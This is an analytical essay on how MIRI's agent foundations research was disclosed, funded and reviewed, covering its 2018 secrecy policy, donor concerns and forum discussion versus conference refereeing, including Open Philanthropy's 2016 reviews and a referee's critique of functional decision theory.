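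The comments also show the kind of feedback MIRI was giving up. John Maxwell noticed that MIRI used "optimization" both in the mathematical sense of finding the highest or lowest value of a function and to describe an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that treating them as one might be confusing MIRI. He could criticize this concept, which was central to the new research, because MIRI had published a few paragraphs about its aims. Charlie Steiner doubted that replacing neural networks would help much, because any system that recognizes cats has to be complicated, but he could only guess what MIRI had in mind instead.

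### How donors judged work they could not see

Larks reviewed the policy a month after MIRI announced it and found it awkward. If donors rewarded only published work, researchers might reveal something dangerous to raise money. But donors who cannot see the work cannot tell whether an organization is withholding it for safety. The research may have produced nothing worth publishing, the staff may enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, or they may even be hiding something bad.

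Larks considered several ways around the problem. Donors could accept secrecy from researchers of impeccable morals whose moral code they understood and trusted, but Larks did not think MIRI, or many other organizations, met that standard. A few large donors could inspect the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not told Larks. Employees might also expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas, though outsiders could only hope they would. MIRI spent a good deal of time answering Larks's questions, but conversations could not replace the research.

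MIRI's income did not collapse after it announced the policy, but a larger share came from one funder. MIRI had 637 donors in 2018, 16% fewer than the year before, but it announced the policy only in late November, and a cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 an unusually good year. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy provided $1.4 million of the $5.1 million that MIRI raised in 2018, or just over a quarter. In 2020, according to MIRI's figures, it provided $4.38 million, roughly two-thirds of the total. Secrecy may have made MIRI more dependent on a funder with the staff to investigate it, although a large grant could have raised Open Philanthropy's share under any policy.

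### The outcome of the secret research

MIRI's reports on the 2017 projects became less optimistic each year. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" but much slower than it wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the work. Some of the staff involved left MIRI, while others tried to rescue the projects or moved on to different experiments.

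The forecast of a net speed-up is hard to reconcile with this outcome, since Soares cited slow progress as one reason for losing hope. Still, the projects might have gone even more slowly in public. They were ambitious and might have failed under any policy, and secrecy could have helped MIRI discover sooner that they would not work. MIRI had no similar public project to compare them with, so the forecast remains unproven.

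Soares did not know whether the project failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. The reason matters to anyone who might try something similar. Outside experts could have helped to identify it, but they had nothing to examine. Because the project was private, other researchers could learn little about which approaches MIRI had tried, beyond the fact that an attempt to replace gradient descent did not work.

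In its 2020 update, MIRI did not release the withheld results or announce a plan to release them. It said only that it might carry some of the ideas into future work in a different form. MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of the projects since. It became more open about its general views in 2021 and 2022, when it published discussions with other researchers about the risks of AI, but these did not explain what its programmers had built. By MIRI's own reasoning, the case for secrecy has weakened, because its leaders now think a new theory would have much less time to affect how people build advanced AI.

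The lack of detail still bothered some potential donors years later. When MIRI (2025) appealed for money on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked for a list of its recent projects and their costs. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving the hours spent and whether the work was ongoing. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated how much work it had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee said MIRI lacked complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one.

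The same employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. That push may not have been the work Soares described in 2020. An employee is also hardly a neutral judge, but outsiders can check the praise for the agent foundations team against its publications. They have to take the employee's word about the research push.

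### The end of the agent foundations team at MIRI

MIRI's next change of strategy also affected its public research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed public communication and policy as the institute's new top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. It still supported several technical research programs then.

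Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but AI was advancing so quickly that they no longer expected such research to yield significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure but raised its own money. It decided a complete separation made the most sense.

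The separation disrupted the team's research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on MIRI's decision process, and later on applying for grants and jobs. When he wrote the post, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had opened an account for small donations. A commenter on the newsletter MIRI (2024) posted on LessWrong, who was advising the team, thought it would be healthier in an organization that believed in its work. According to a later comment, a new organization, AFFINE, had applied for funding for several former MIRI researchers but had received only a little.

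Several of them have since joined a new team at an organization called Resolution, which Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Its members are Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team and to recruit more researchers.

MIRI's leaders gave up on the secret projects in 2020 and on the agent foundations team in 2024 for much the same reason. They expected the work to take too long. Some of the team's research was public, so secrecy cannot fully explain MIRI's disappointment. Secrecy had more effect on what other people could use afterward, because only people who were inside MIRI can build on the withheld code, while *Logical Induction* and Cartesian frames are still available to anyone.

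The episode provides little evidence about public work that hasn't been peer reviewed. Larks's review of 2017 discussed forum posts in which MIRI researchers posed and solved a problem about agents that model one another. Larks decided to wait for a paper before giving full credit, because unfinished posts are hard for outsiders to evaluate. But Larks could still read the posts and describe the problem they solved, which was impossible with the research MIRI withheld in 2018.

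## How does forum discussion compare with refereeing in speed, candor and thoroughness?

A LessWrong post can attract useful criticism on the day it appears, while authors at a large machine learning conference wait about two months for their first reviews and four for a decision. Forum authors also find it easier to publish unfinished ideas and admit doubts. Forums are less thorough, because nobody has to read a long argument to the end. But refereeing can be unreliable. When two committees at the same conference judged the same papers, each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

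### From draft to annual review

Anyone with an account can post a new theorem about logical inductors on LessWrong, although moderators look at a newcomer's first post before it goes live. Some authors share a private draft with colleagues before posting, so the most detailed criticism may be hidden from later readers.

Readers then vote. Each user has a score called *karma*, and votes from users with high karma count for more. The front page favors recent posts with many points. Moderators also *curate* a few posts, featuring them prominently and emailing them to subscribers. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score based on its own members' votes.

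A vote comes with no explanation. One reader may upvote a theorem after checking the proof, another because the question is interesting, and a third because they trust the author. Karma is also sitewide, so someone who earned it with popular essays has extra influence over how visible a result in logic is.

Comments appear under the post, and readers can vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. If a commenter finds a gap in a proof, the author can reply, correct the text or add a warning at the top. The author can also ignore the comment, since no editor decides whether the response is adequate.

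Good posts can go unnoticed, so a low score does not show whether readers missed a post or read it and found it poor. One user complained that decent posts about AI often got lost among weaker ones, and listed several that had received few votes. Another user had read one of them and thought its author did not understand the basic arguments, and the first user then crossed it off the list.

In LessWrong's annual review, users nominate posts roughly one to two years old, write reviews of them and vote on which have lasting value. By then it is easier to see whether anyone has used an idea. But the reviewers are volunteers, and people can vote for a post without having read its proofs. One participant in a discussion of the process thought that detailed reviews would be more useful soon after publication, and that the annual review was better suited to broad questions about a post's importance.

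### How long authors wait

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, give the dates for NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Submissions were due on 28 May. Authors saw their first reviews on 3 August, 67 days later, and had a week to respond. They learned the decisions on 28 September, 123 days after the deadline. NeurIPS (2025) still scheduled eight weeks between opening author responses and announcing decisions.

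Journals can take much longer, but the dates of published papers are a poor measure of how long refereeing takes. The gap of over three years for Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem, for example, includes any time before he submitted it and after the editors accepted it. The wait after acceptance can be long. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025) argues that open review by many readers would judge papers better than journals do. Its journal accepted it in January 2022 and gives April 2025 as the date of electronic publication.

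LessWrong has no comparable schedule. A comment can arrive within minutes, but checking ten pages of proof takes a reader as long as it would take a referee. A user who wanted to add structured reviews to the site thought busy researchers would probably need at least about a week to finish one. A forum saves time mainly by removing the wait for a deadline, for reviewers or for a committee's decision.

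Conference refereeing provides more reliable coverage than forum discussion. When NeurIPS released its initial reviews in 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three. A forum post may get a dozen comments in a day, none of them from someone who has read the whole argument. Authors can also post a preprint while referees consider the paper, in which case slow refereeing delays expert feedback and certification but not readers' access to the result.

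### Unfinished ideas and open disagreement

An author can post a guess on a forum and invite others to refute it, as Scott Garrabrant did with his conjecture about proof length, which turned out to be false. A conference paper would normally leave out a failed conjecture.

Forum writers often say how confident they are and concede points in public. In a LessWrong thread about whether alignment research needed more review, one researcher doubted that reviewers would catch authors' confusions, arguing that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to do so. Another participant replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes, not fewer. The first researcher agreed that the original claim was too strong but still expected reviewers to miss the problems.

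Forums are also a natural place to admit that an approach has failed. Such admissions help other researchers only if they include technical details, which MIRI's 2020 announcement about its secret research lacked.

Conferences keep more of their disagreements private than forums do. During the 2021 NeurIPS review, only the assigned committee members could see a submission. The organizers published the reviews of accepted papers but kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. Objections on LessWrong usually stay under the post, but a researcher who has the same idea as a rejected conference author may never find out what the referees thought was wrong with it.

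Anonymity makes it easier for a referee to be blunt, but Arvan and colleagues point out that it can also protect bullies and people who write mercilessly harsh reports. LessWrong allows pseudonyms, but regular users build reputations under them, and many people in a small field know one another.

### Reasons for silence and agreement

One person involved in running the Alignment Forum recalled that when it opened, nearly everyone working on alignment had read the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by Eliezer Yudkowsky. This shared background saved time, but it may also have led people to overlook the same problems.

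Many alignment researchers did not take part in the forum. In its early years, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley estimated that only two people from CHAI, one from OpenAI and one from DeepMind really belonged to it. CHAI had about ten graduate students, plus professors and other staff. The researcher thought that people close to MIRI and people in the rest of the field did not understand why each other's work might be useful. If so, either group's ratings of the other's work would be a poor guide to its value.

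The readers best able to follow an agent foundations post are often those who already accept its starting point. They may notice a missing step in a proof but not ask whether the post's definition describes any real agent. A skeptical logician or machine learning researcher might ask that immediately, but is unlikely to come across the post.

Readers also defer to one another. They can see who wrote a post and what earlier commenters thought before they form an opinion. The CHAI researcher pointed out that when fifty experts argue for a claim and one argues against it, a non-expert should usually believe the fifty, even if the lone critic sounds more convincing. This is a sensible way to decide what to believe, but if the non-expert also votes that way, the score rises without anyone else having examined the argument.

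Some people avoid public criticism or public posting. A commenter on one of the forum's review experiments reported that fear for their reputations discouraged many people, including highly accomplished authors, from posting. The commenter added that an author's friends will read a public review on a forum, unlike one on OpenReview, the website many conferences use.

Public criticism also takes more work to write than private criticism. One alignment researcher usually sent comments on papers privately and estimated that public versions would take perhaps ten times as much effort, because strangers would need more background and the researcher would want to meet a higher standard. A post with no serious objections in the comments may therefore have received several by email.

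### The Alignment Forum's review experiments

A small group of Alignment Forum users tried to provide more detailed criticism. They asked which posts people wanted reviewed, then published reviews. After the first two, a commenter asked whether the group should get an author's permission before reviewing a post. One of the organizers replied that anyone publishing research in the open should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that the group should at least notify authors first.

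The commenter also worried that a prominent negative review would discourage people from sharing rough ideas. This concern is valid, because authors post early partly to avoid the scrutiny a finished paper would receive. Authors could mark posts as ready for review, which would protect tentative work, but those who most need criticism might never ask for it.

Another proposal was to use LessWrong's annual review to evaluate alignment research from the whole field. The CHAI researcher objected that people outside MIRI's circle would probably consider taking part a waste of time. Newcomers might then treat one group's ranking as the judgment of the field, especially if the site called the process a review. Someone suggested giving MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind each a fixed share of the votes, but this would not have made their researchers want to participate. In a later year, the organizers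 let people nominate work from outside LessWrong but did little to advertise the option.

Participants in these discussions also disagreed about what a review should examine. One distinguished between whether a project is important and whether its details are right. Academic referees usually consider both, but this participant thought that discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum contained plenty about importance and not much about details. A researcher who had reviewed for academic venues agreed that referees there briefly check that a paper is new and addresses a recognized problem, then concentrate on the details of its methods and arguments. The researcher expected forum reviews to repeat old disagreements about which research was worth doing.

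These are the impressions of experienced users, who had not counted comments. They were talking about alignment research in general, and one of their concerns was that forum readers often lack the training to judge machine learning papers. Readers of agent foundations posts may be better prepared to check a proof. Arguments about importance are also more useful in this field than in most, because choosing the right definition is often the hardest part. Still, readers can argue for weeks about whether a definition is worth studying and miss an error in a proof.

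### How often conference referees agree

The forums' weaknesses would matter less if refereeing were equally unreliable. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%).

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. They duplicated a tenth of the submissions without telling the committees, which left 882 papers to compare after early withdrawals and rejections. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. They would have disagreed on about 35% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Even so, a second committee would have rejected 50.6% of the accepted papers.

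When Beygelzimer and colleagues left out disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as borderline, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. But in 24 cases the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. They agreed even less about the best work. One would have given 29 papers a special presentation and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Most of the experiment's 203 disagreements seem to have been about how good a paper was, not whether it was correct. The organizers accepted any duplicated paper that either committee wanted, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers on this ground, though each had been recommended by one of the committees. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

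Newer estimates are similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), by an independent researcher, used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate how much of each score reflected the paper and how much the reviewer. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and found that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. The method probably makes review look somewhat too consistent. With four reviewers per paper, it gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, compared with 26.6% in the NeurIPS experiment once Huang left out withdrawn papers.

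Individual reviewers also often disagree. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analyzes reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. A second reviewer agreed with the direction of the first reviewer's preference 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *PRAIB* (2026) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when everyone agrees. Human reviewers scored between 0.32 and 0.37 at ICLR and between 0.18 and 0.26 at NeurIPS.

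These figures come mainly from computer science conferences, where reviewers must judge novelty and importance as well as correctness. Two logicians refereeing a theorem for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* may well agree more often. But journals are not necessarily more careful about errors. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* argues that journal review rarely prioritizes checking accuracy. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) concludes that assessing the system fairly would require more comprehensive and rigorous data.

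### The argument for review by the crowd

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) argue that the evidence already justifies moving peer review to after publication. Researchers would put their papers online whenever they thought them ready, and journals would then choose which of these papers to review. Other people could use a result without waiting for referees, and researchers could decide for themselves which papers deserve their time. Heesen and Bright doubt that journals are good at picking out the best work, since referees agree so little.

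LessWrong and the Alignment Forum already follow much of this plan, but they have no equivalent of the journals that would later select papers. Heesen and Bright admit that without peer review, outsiders might lose a useful sign of expert approval, and famous authors might get an even larger share of the attention. They do not think current evidence settles how serious either problem would be.

Arvan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect a crowd to judge well. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to a group deciding a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If the question has a correct answer, and members judge independently and are right more than half the time on average, then a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer.

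In an example with invented figures, three referees vote on whether a paper is good, and each is right 70% of the time. There is a 34.3% chance that all three are right and a 44.1% chance that exactly two are, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. Forum readers might be less expert and right only 60% of the time.

| Judges | Each is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 referees | 70% | 78% |
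| 11 readers | 60% | 75% |
| 25 readers | 60% | 85% |

Eleven readers do slightly worse than the three referees, and twenty-five do better. It is plausible that each referee is right 70% of the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that two reviewers agree 61% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each must be right about 73% of the time.

Arvan and colleagues extend the argument to numerical scores. If independent reviewers' scores vary around the paper's true quality with variance σ², the average of *n* scores has variance σ²/*n*, so having four times as many reviewers halves the typical error. In a third version, reviewers value different features of a paper, and their individual biases tend to cancel out as the group grows.

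Arvan and colleagues' argument for open review depends on a crowd producing more reviews than a journal does, and they accept that their reasoning would favor journals if open review led to fewer reviews per paper. They point out that journals waste many of the reports they collect. If a paper goes to three journals in turn and gets two reports at each, the third editor normally sees only the last two, while public reviews would let everyone read all six.

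They have little evidence about which would happen. They give two examples of papers that attracted careful public criticism. One was a "theory of everything" that a physicist outside academia posted in 2007. The other was Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, about 500 pages long, which mathematicians debated on blogs and in preprints before a journal accepted it in 2020. Both authors claimed to have solved famous problems. A technical result about logical inductors would probably get far less attention.

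### Objections to the jury argument

Arvan and colleagues concede that their argument fails if journals choose much better reviewers than a crowd would provide, but they doubt that journals do. In a 1982 study they cite, researchers resubmitted twelve published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them. Nine reached review, and referees and editors rejected eight of these without realizing that the journal had already published them. But low agreement among referees is not evidence that forum readers are better, and Arvan and colleagues know of no direct data on how reliable crowd reviewers are.

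A crowd can make up for differences in skill by giving better judges more weight, if it knows who they are. LessWrong does this crudely by weighting votes by karma, which nobody has shown to predict skill at judging mathematics. Arvan and colleagues also suggest showing experts' ratings beside everyone else's, and the Alignment Forum's separate score for members comes closer to that. Readers could look more closely when the two ratings differ widely.

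Independence is the hardest condition for a forum to meet. Suppose that half the time all twenty-five readers copy the first commenter, who is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they judge for themselves. The majority is then right only 72% of the time, less often than the three referees. Averaging scores also helps less when readers aren't independent. If every pair of readers' scores has a correlation of 0.2, the average of twenty-five scores is only about as accurate as the average of four independent ones.

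Arvan and colleagues reply that seeing other people's opinions is not always harmful. Prediction markets do at least as well as surveys of researchers at predicting whether an experiment will replicate, even though traders can see what others think. This is encouraging for forums, but traders lose money when they follow a mistaken crowd, while LessWrong voters don't. Conference referees are not fully independent either. Huang cites research showing that disagreement among ICLR reviewers falls by roughly 9–10% after authors reply and reviewers see one another's scores.

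Muller (2025) argues in *Crowd-sourced peer review* that larger crowds can be worse at recognizing revolutionary work. In his model, established researchers favor papers that fit their own, and the chance that a revolutionary idea gets published falls toward zero as the number of reviewers grows. By the jury theorem, if each reader has a 40% chance of judging an unorthodox paper correctly, a majority of twenty-five readers will do so 15% of the time. On LessWrong, such a paper would still be public, but downvotes could push it out of sight. Journals have this problem too if they choose referees from the same establishment, although a small panel is more likely to have a sympathetic majority by luck.

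*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) objects that Heesen and Bright left out the burden of changing systems, overlooked ways in which review before publication can prevent bias, and ignored the disadvantages of having many more papers in circulation. The first objection matters less for agent foundations, because the forums already exist. The other two apply more directly, since NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers while LessWrong displays them, and LessWrong users already complain that good posts get lost.

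### Finding an error in a proof

The jury theorem is about majority decisions, but a single reader can find a mistake in a proof and point to the false step, which others can then confirm fairly easily. The relevant measure is therefore the chance that at least one reader finds the mistake.

If each of *n* independent readers has a probability *p* of finding an error, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a referee who has agreed to check a proof has a 30% chance of finding a given error, and a casual forum reader has a 5% chance.

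| Readers | Each finds the error | At least one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 referees | 30% | 51% |
| 20 forum readers | 5% | 64% |
| 3 forum readers | 5% | 14% |

The forum needs fourteen such readers to match the two referees, counting only those who look at the relevant part of the proof. LessWrong's vote totals do not show how many readers did so. Arvan and colleagues found no formal studies of how widely people discuss even arXiv preprints in mathematics and physics. If forum comments are mostly about a project's importance, the number of readers who check a long proof is probably much closer to three than to twenty.

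Shared blind spots also reduce the advantage of having many readers. Suppose half of all errors depend on an assumption that everyone on the forum takes for granted, so no forum reader finds them. Each reader finds the other errors 10% of the time, which keeps the average at 5%. Twenty readers now find an error only 44% of the time, down from 64%. If two referees had the same blind spot and each found the other errors 60% of the time, their joint chance of finding an error would fall from 51% to 42%.

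In this example, twenty more forum readers would raise the chance of finding an error from 44% to 49%. The chance would rise to 61% if the paper instead got one referee who does not share the assumption and who finds any kind of error 30% of the time.

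## What did forum readers and outside referees find when they checked the work?

In 2016 a reviewer for Open Philanthropy found gaps in the main proof of a MIRI paper that had been online for less than five months, and MIRI repaired them. Forum readers have caught mistakes too, including a false theorem in 2025. In both cases the authors accepted the correction quickly. Disagreements about whether a result mattered, or whether its authors had interpreted it correctly, lasted much longer, and neither referees nor forum readers settled them.

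### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers or results and sent four of them to outside computer scientists (seven professors and a graduate student). Open Philanthropy's technical advisers also read them. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) contains the reviews of the three papers that were already public.

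Unlike ordinary referees, these reviewers had no decision to make about publication. Open Philanthropy, the funder, asked the outside reviewers how long someone else would need to get similar results, and asked its own advisers how promising the work was for AI safety. It had also asked MIRI to favor papers by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute.

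*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed the reviewers most. It is about software that must check a new version of itself before installing it. By Gödel's theorems, a consistent logic powerful enough for this job cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot just trust every proof in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar let a program that can survive *n* rounds of replacement approve a successor that can survive *n* − 1. Each extra round requires a stronger assumption that very large sets exist. They built this method into HOL, a logic that programmers use to check proofs by computer.

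The outside reviewer believed Fallenstein and Kumar had built the first working system of its kind in a general-purpose logic, and found their paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer also noticed a limitation that non-experts could easily miss. The paper described a proof system inside HOL, but Fallenstein and Kumar apparently had not built the working proof checker that self-updating software would need.

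*Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein and two others, was received less favorably. It gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. One outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but did not see why anyone should want the particular properties the paper guarantees. The reviewer also suspected that no general method could tell a user how close the current probability was to its final value. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If it took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, it would need about 18 billion billion steps at *n* = 6.

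The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, fared worst. The table compares the verdicts with Soares's advance estimates of each paper's chance of a "good" outside review.

| Paper | Outsiders' estimate of the work needed | Advisers' view of its promise for AI safety | Soares's forecast of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | Well under a year, for one of about 20 people with the right background | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" | 10% |
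| *Inductive Coherence* | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | One said a day or two for a good graduate student; the other said weeks for an expert, plus a month or two for a correct write-up | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" | 8% |

Of the three papers, only *Proof-Producing Reflection* had already appeared at a refereed conference. It was also the only one with an author, Kumar, who was a major contributor to the software that specialists in its subject use. Three papers are too few to tell whether refereeing, Kumar's expertise or the topic made the difference.

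### The gaps in a proof

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor study a forecaster that learns each answer only after a delay, and the delays keep growing. They wanted a simple model of how to predict very long computations from shorter ones that have finished.

Garrabrant and his co-authors use coin tosses to show why adding up forecasters' errors, the usual way to compare them, fails. The forecasters predict one fair coin once before seeing it, the next coin ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on. The best prediction is always 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. A gambler who is always certain of heads has an error of 0 or 1. More than 90% of the predictions made so far are about the latest coin, so if it lands heads, the gambler's average error is below 0.1 and he looks better than the ideal forecaster. When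 a later coin lands tails, a gambler who always bets on tails looks best instead.

EvOp, an algorithm by Garrabrant and his co-authors, compares two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the previous one's answer is known. In the coin example, this means a gambler can get credit for only one prediction about each coin. They prove that if some forecaster makes the best possible predictions on a series of questions, EvOp eventually predicts the answers to those questions equally well.

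To prove this, they have to show that the ideal forecaster's score cannot become arbitrarily bad. They treat part of the score as a random walk whose steps average zero, then bound the chance that it drifts too far. An outside reviewer found several problems with this argument:

- The steps average zero if one knows only what the forecaster knew when it made each prediction. But the variables in the proof also depended on the length of the test series, which might reveal something about later outcomes.
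- The proof took a bound that holds for a threshold fixed in advance and applied it to a threshold that depended on chance. The reviewer showed why this is invalid. If the threshold may depend on chance, one can set it equal to wherever the walk ends up. The walk is then certain to reach it, while the bound gives a probability below 1.
- The authors had assumed without proof that their variables formed a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the past only through the one before it.

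The reviewer said that these problems left the theorem unproved, though considerable effort could probably fix them. The reviewer also suggested how to deal with the threshold. Soares (2016) conceded in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor wrote a clarification, and MIRI updated the arXiv paper the same month the reviews came out.

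The current version addresses the first problem in a footnote. It explains that whether a question belongs in the test series depends only on observations from before its answer arrives, so knowing that it belongs adds no information about the answer. For the threshold, the proof now calculates a bound for each fixed length of the series and adds up the bounds, much as the reviewer had suggested, and the theorem did not have to change.

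MIRI did not correct everything. The reviewer pointed out that a 2013 paper by Pooria Joulani and others allowed unbounded delays if they grew slowly enough, and that the authors had missed a similar result by Kent Quanrud and Daniel Khashabi. The current version, which no editor checked against the reviewer's comments, cites Quanrud and Khashabi but still describes Joulani's framework as limited to bounded delays.

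The outsiders also made mistakes. The reviewer who found the gaps asked why the authors had not tried the simplest standard method, which averages the forecasters and gives more weight to those with smaller past errors. Soares replied that this method fails on the coin example. When many predictions concern the same coin and it lands heads, the gambler who bet on heads gets nearly all the weight, and that gambler's forecast then dominates the prediction for the next coin.

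Another outside reviewer doubted the coin example itself, thinking that the ideal forecaster's expected *regret*, its shortfall against the best rival, would vanish on average. That is true if the best rival is the forecaster with the lowest expected error, because each gambler's expected error is 0.5. But the paper measures regret against whichever forecaster turns out to have done best. After each coin, one of the gamblers is ahead by at least 0.15 per prediction, so the average regret does not vanish. The claim was right under the paper's definition, though the reviewer's confusion suggests that the paper should have explained the difference.

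### Did the reviewers misread the purpose?

Soares agreed with many of the criticisms, including that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone. *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations between statements, for instance by not giving two incompatible claims probabilities that total more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* learns from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. Soares found it interesting that the simplest ways of achieving these two goals did not seem compatible. Work on combining them led to logical induction, which does both.

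None of the outside reviewers saw logical induction. When Open Philanthropy was commissioning their reviews, MIRI had not yet written up the result and asked the funder to keep it confidential. Two people working with the funder did review it after MIRI presented it to them in person. MIRI (2016) argued that the new result made it more confident than the reviewers that the two papers were steps in the right direction, and admitted that its exposition might be weak. A reviewer who receives one paper can hardly judge how it might combine with another, especially if neither explains why the combination would be valuable.

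Some of the disagreement was about standards. Soares defended the slow algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* by comparing it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. By that standard, an algorithm that finishes is progress. But the reviewer had taken seriously the paper's stated motivation, which was how to reason with too little computing time, so it was reasonable to ask how the algorithm would help with that.

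Eliezer Yudkowsky had anticipated another objection in an email that Soares published with his replies. Yudkowsky expected the most useful ideas in AI safety to have simple cores, and expected reviewers who had not struggled with the problem to think they could have invented them. If so, the number of weeks an expert needs to reproduce a result is a poor measure of its value, because posing the problem may have been the hard part. But trivial results look simple too, so a funder needs another way to tell which simple results are valuable.

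Soares correctly predicted that reviewers would object to the lack of standard simplifications in *Asymptotic Convergence*. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws", but he had missed weaknesses in a proof he had helped to write.

### How the reviews affected MIRI's funding

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, with less confidence, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research the funder might support. Open Philanthropy likened the output it had reviewed to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

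The funder considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 for one year. The reviews alone would not have justified that grant, but the funder also valued MIRI's early role in describing the problem of aligning AI with human values, wanted a variety of approaches, and was unsure of its own technical judgment. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be more optimistic about MIRI's work.

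In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had planned to reconsider its support. An important reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy described as outstanding and interested in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

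One favorable review did not persuade the other advisers, and on balance their views still left the funder skeptical. But the funder only needed to think there was a reasonable chance that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable, even if it would probably not succeed. One excellent researcher's enthusiasm is better evidence of that chance than of an average level of quality. A journal editor with one enthusiastic report and several doubtful ones would often reject the paper.

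### A referee's case against functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic philosopher, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's long paper on functional decision theory for a journal. Schwarz (2018) recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. He does not usually publish his reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well-known people from outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers had not taken up their theory.

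He thought the paper made a significant point but was not clear enough, did not properly relate its ideas to the existing literature, and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments. He also thought the theory was wrong, but treated that as a separate matter.

One of his examples is about a man deciding whether to have a child. The man is sure parenthood would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father probably faced the same choice and used functional decision theory to make it.

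Suppose, using invented figures, that a happy childless life is worth 10 to the man, life as a miserable parent is worth 1, and never existing is worth 0. There is a 95% chance that his father followed functional decision theory and a 5% chance that his father would have had a child regardless. Under the theory, the man should choose as if he were setting the output of his father's reasoning as well as his own. If that output is "have a child", he exists and is miserable, which is worth 1. If it is "don't", he has a 95% chance of never existing and a 5% chance of being happy, which is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Under the theory, he should therefore have the child.

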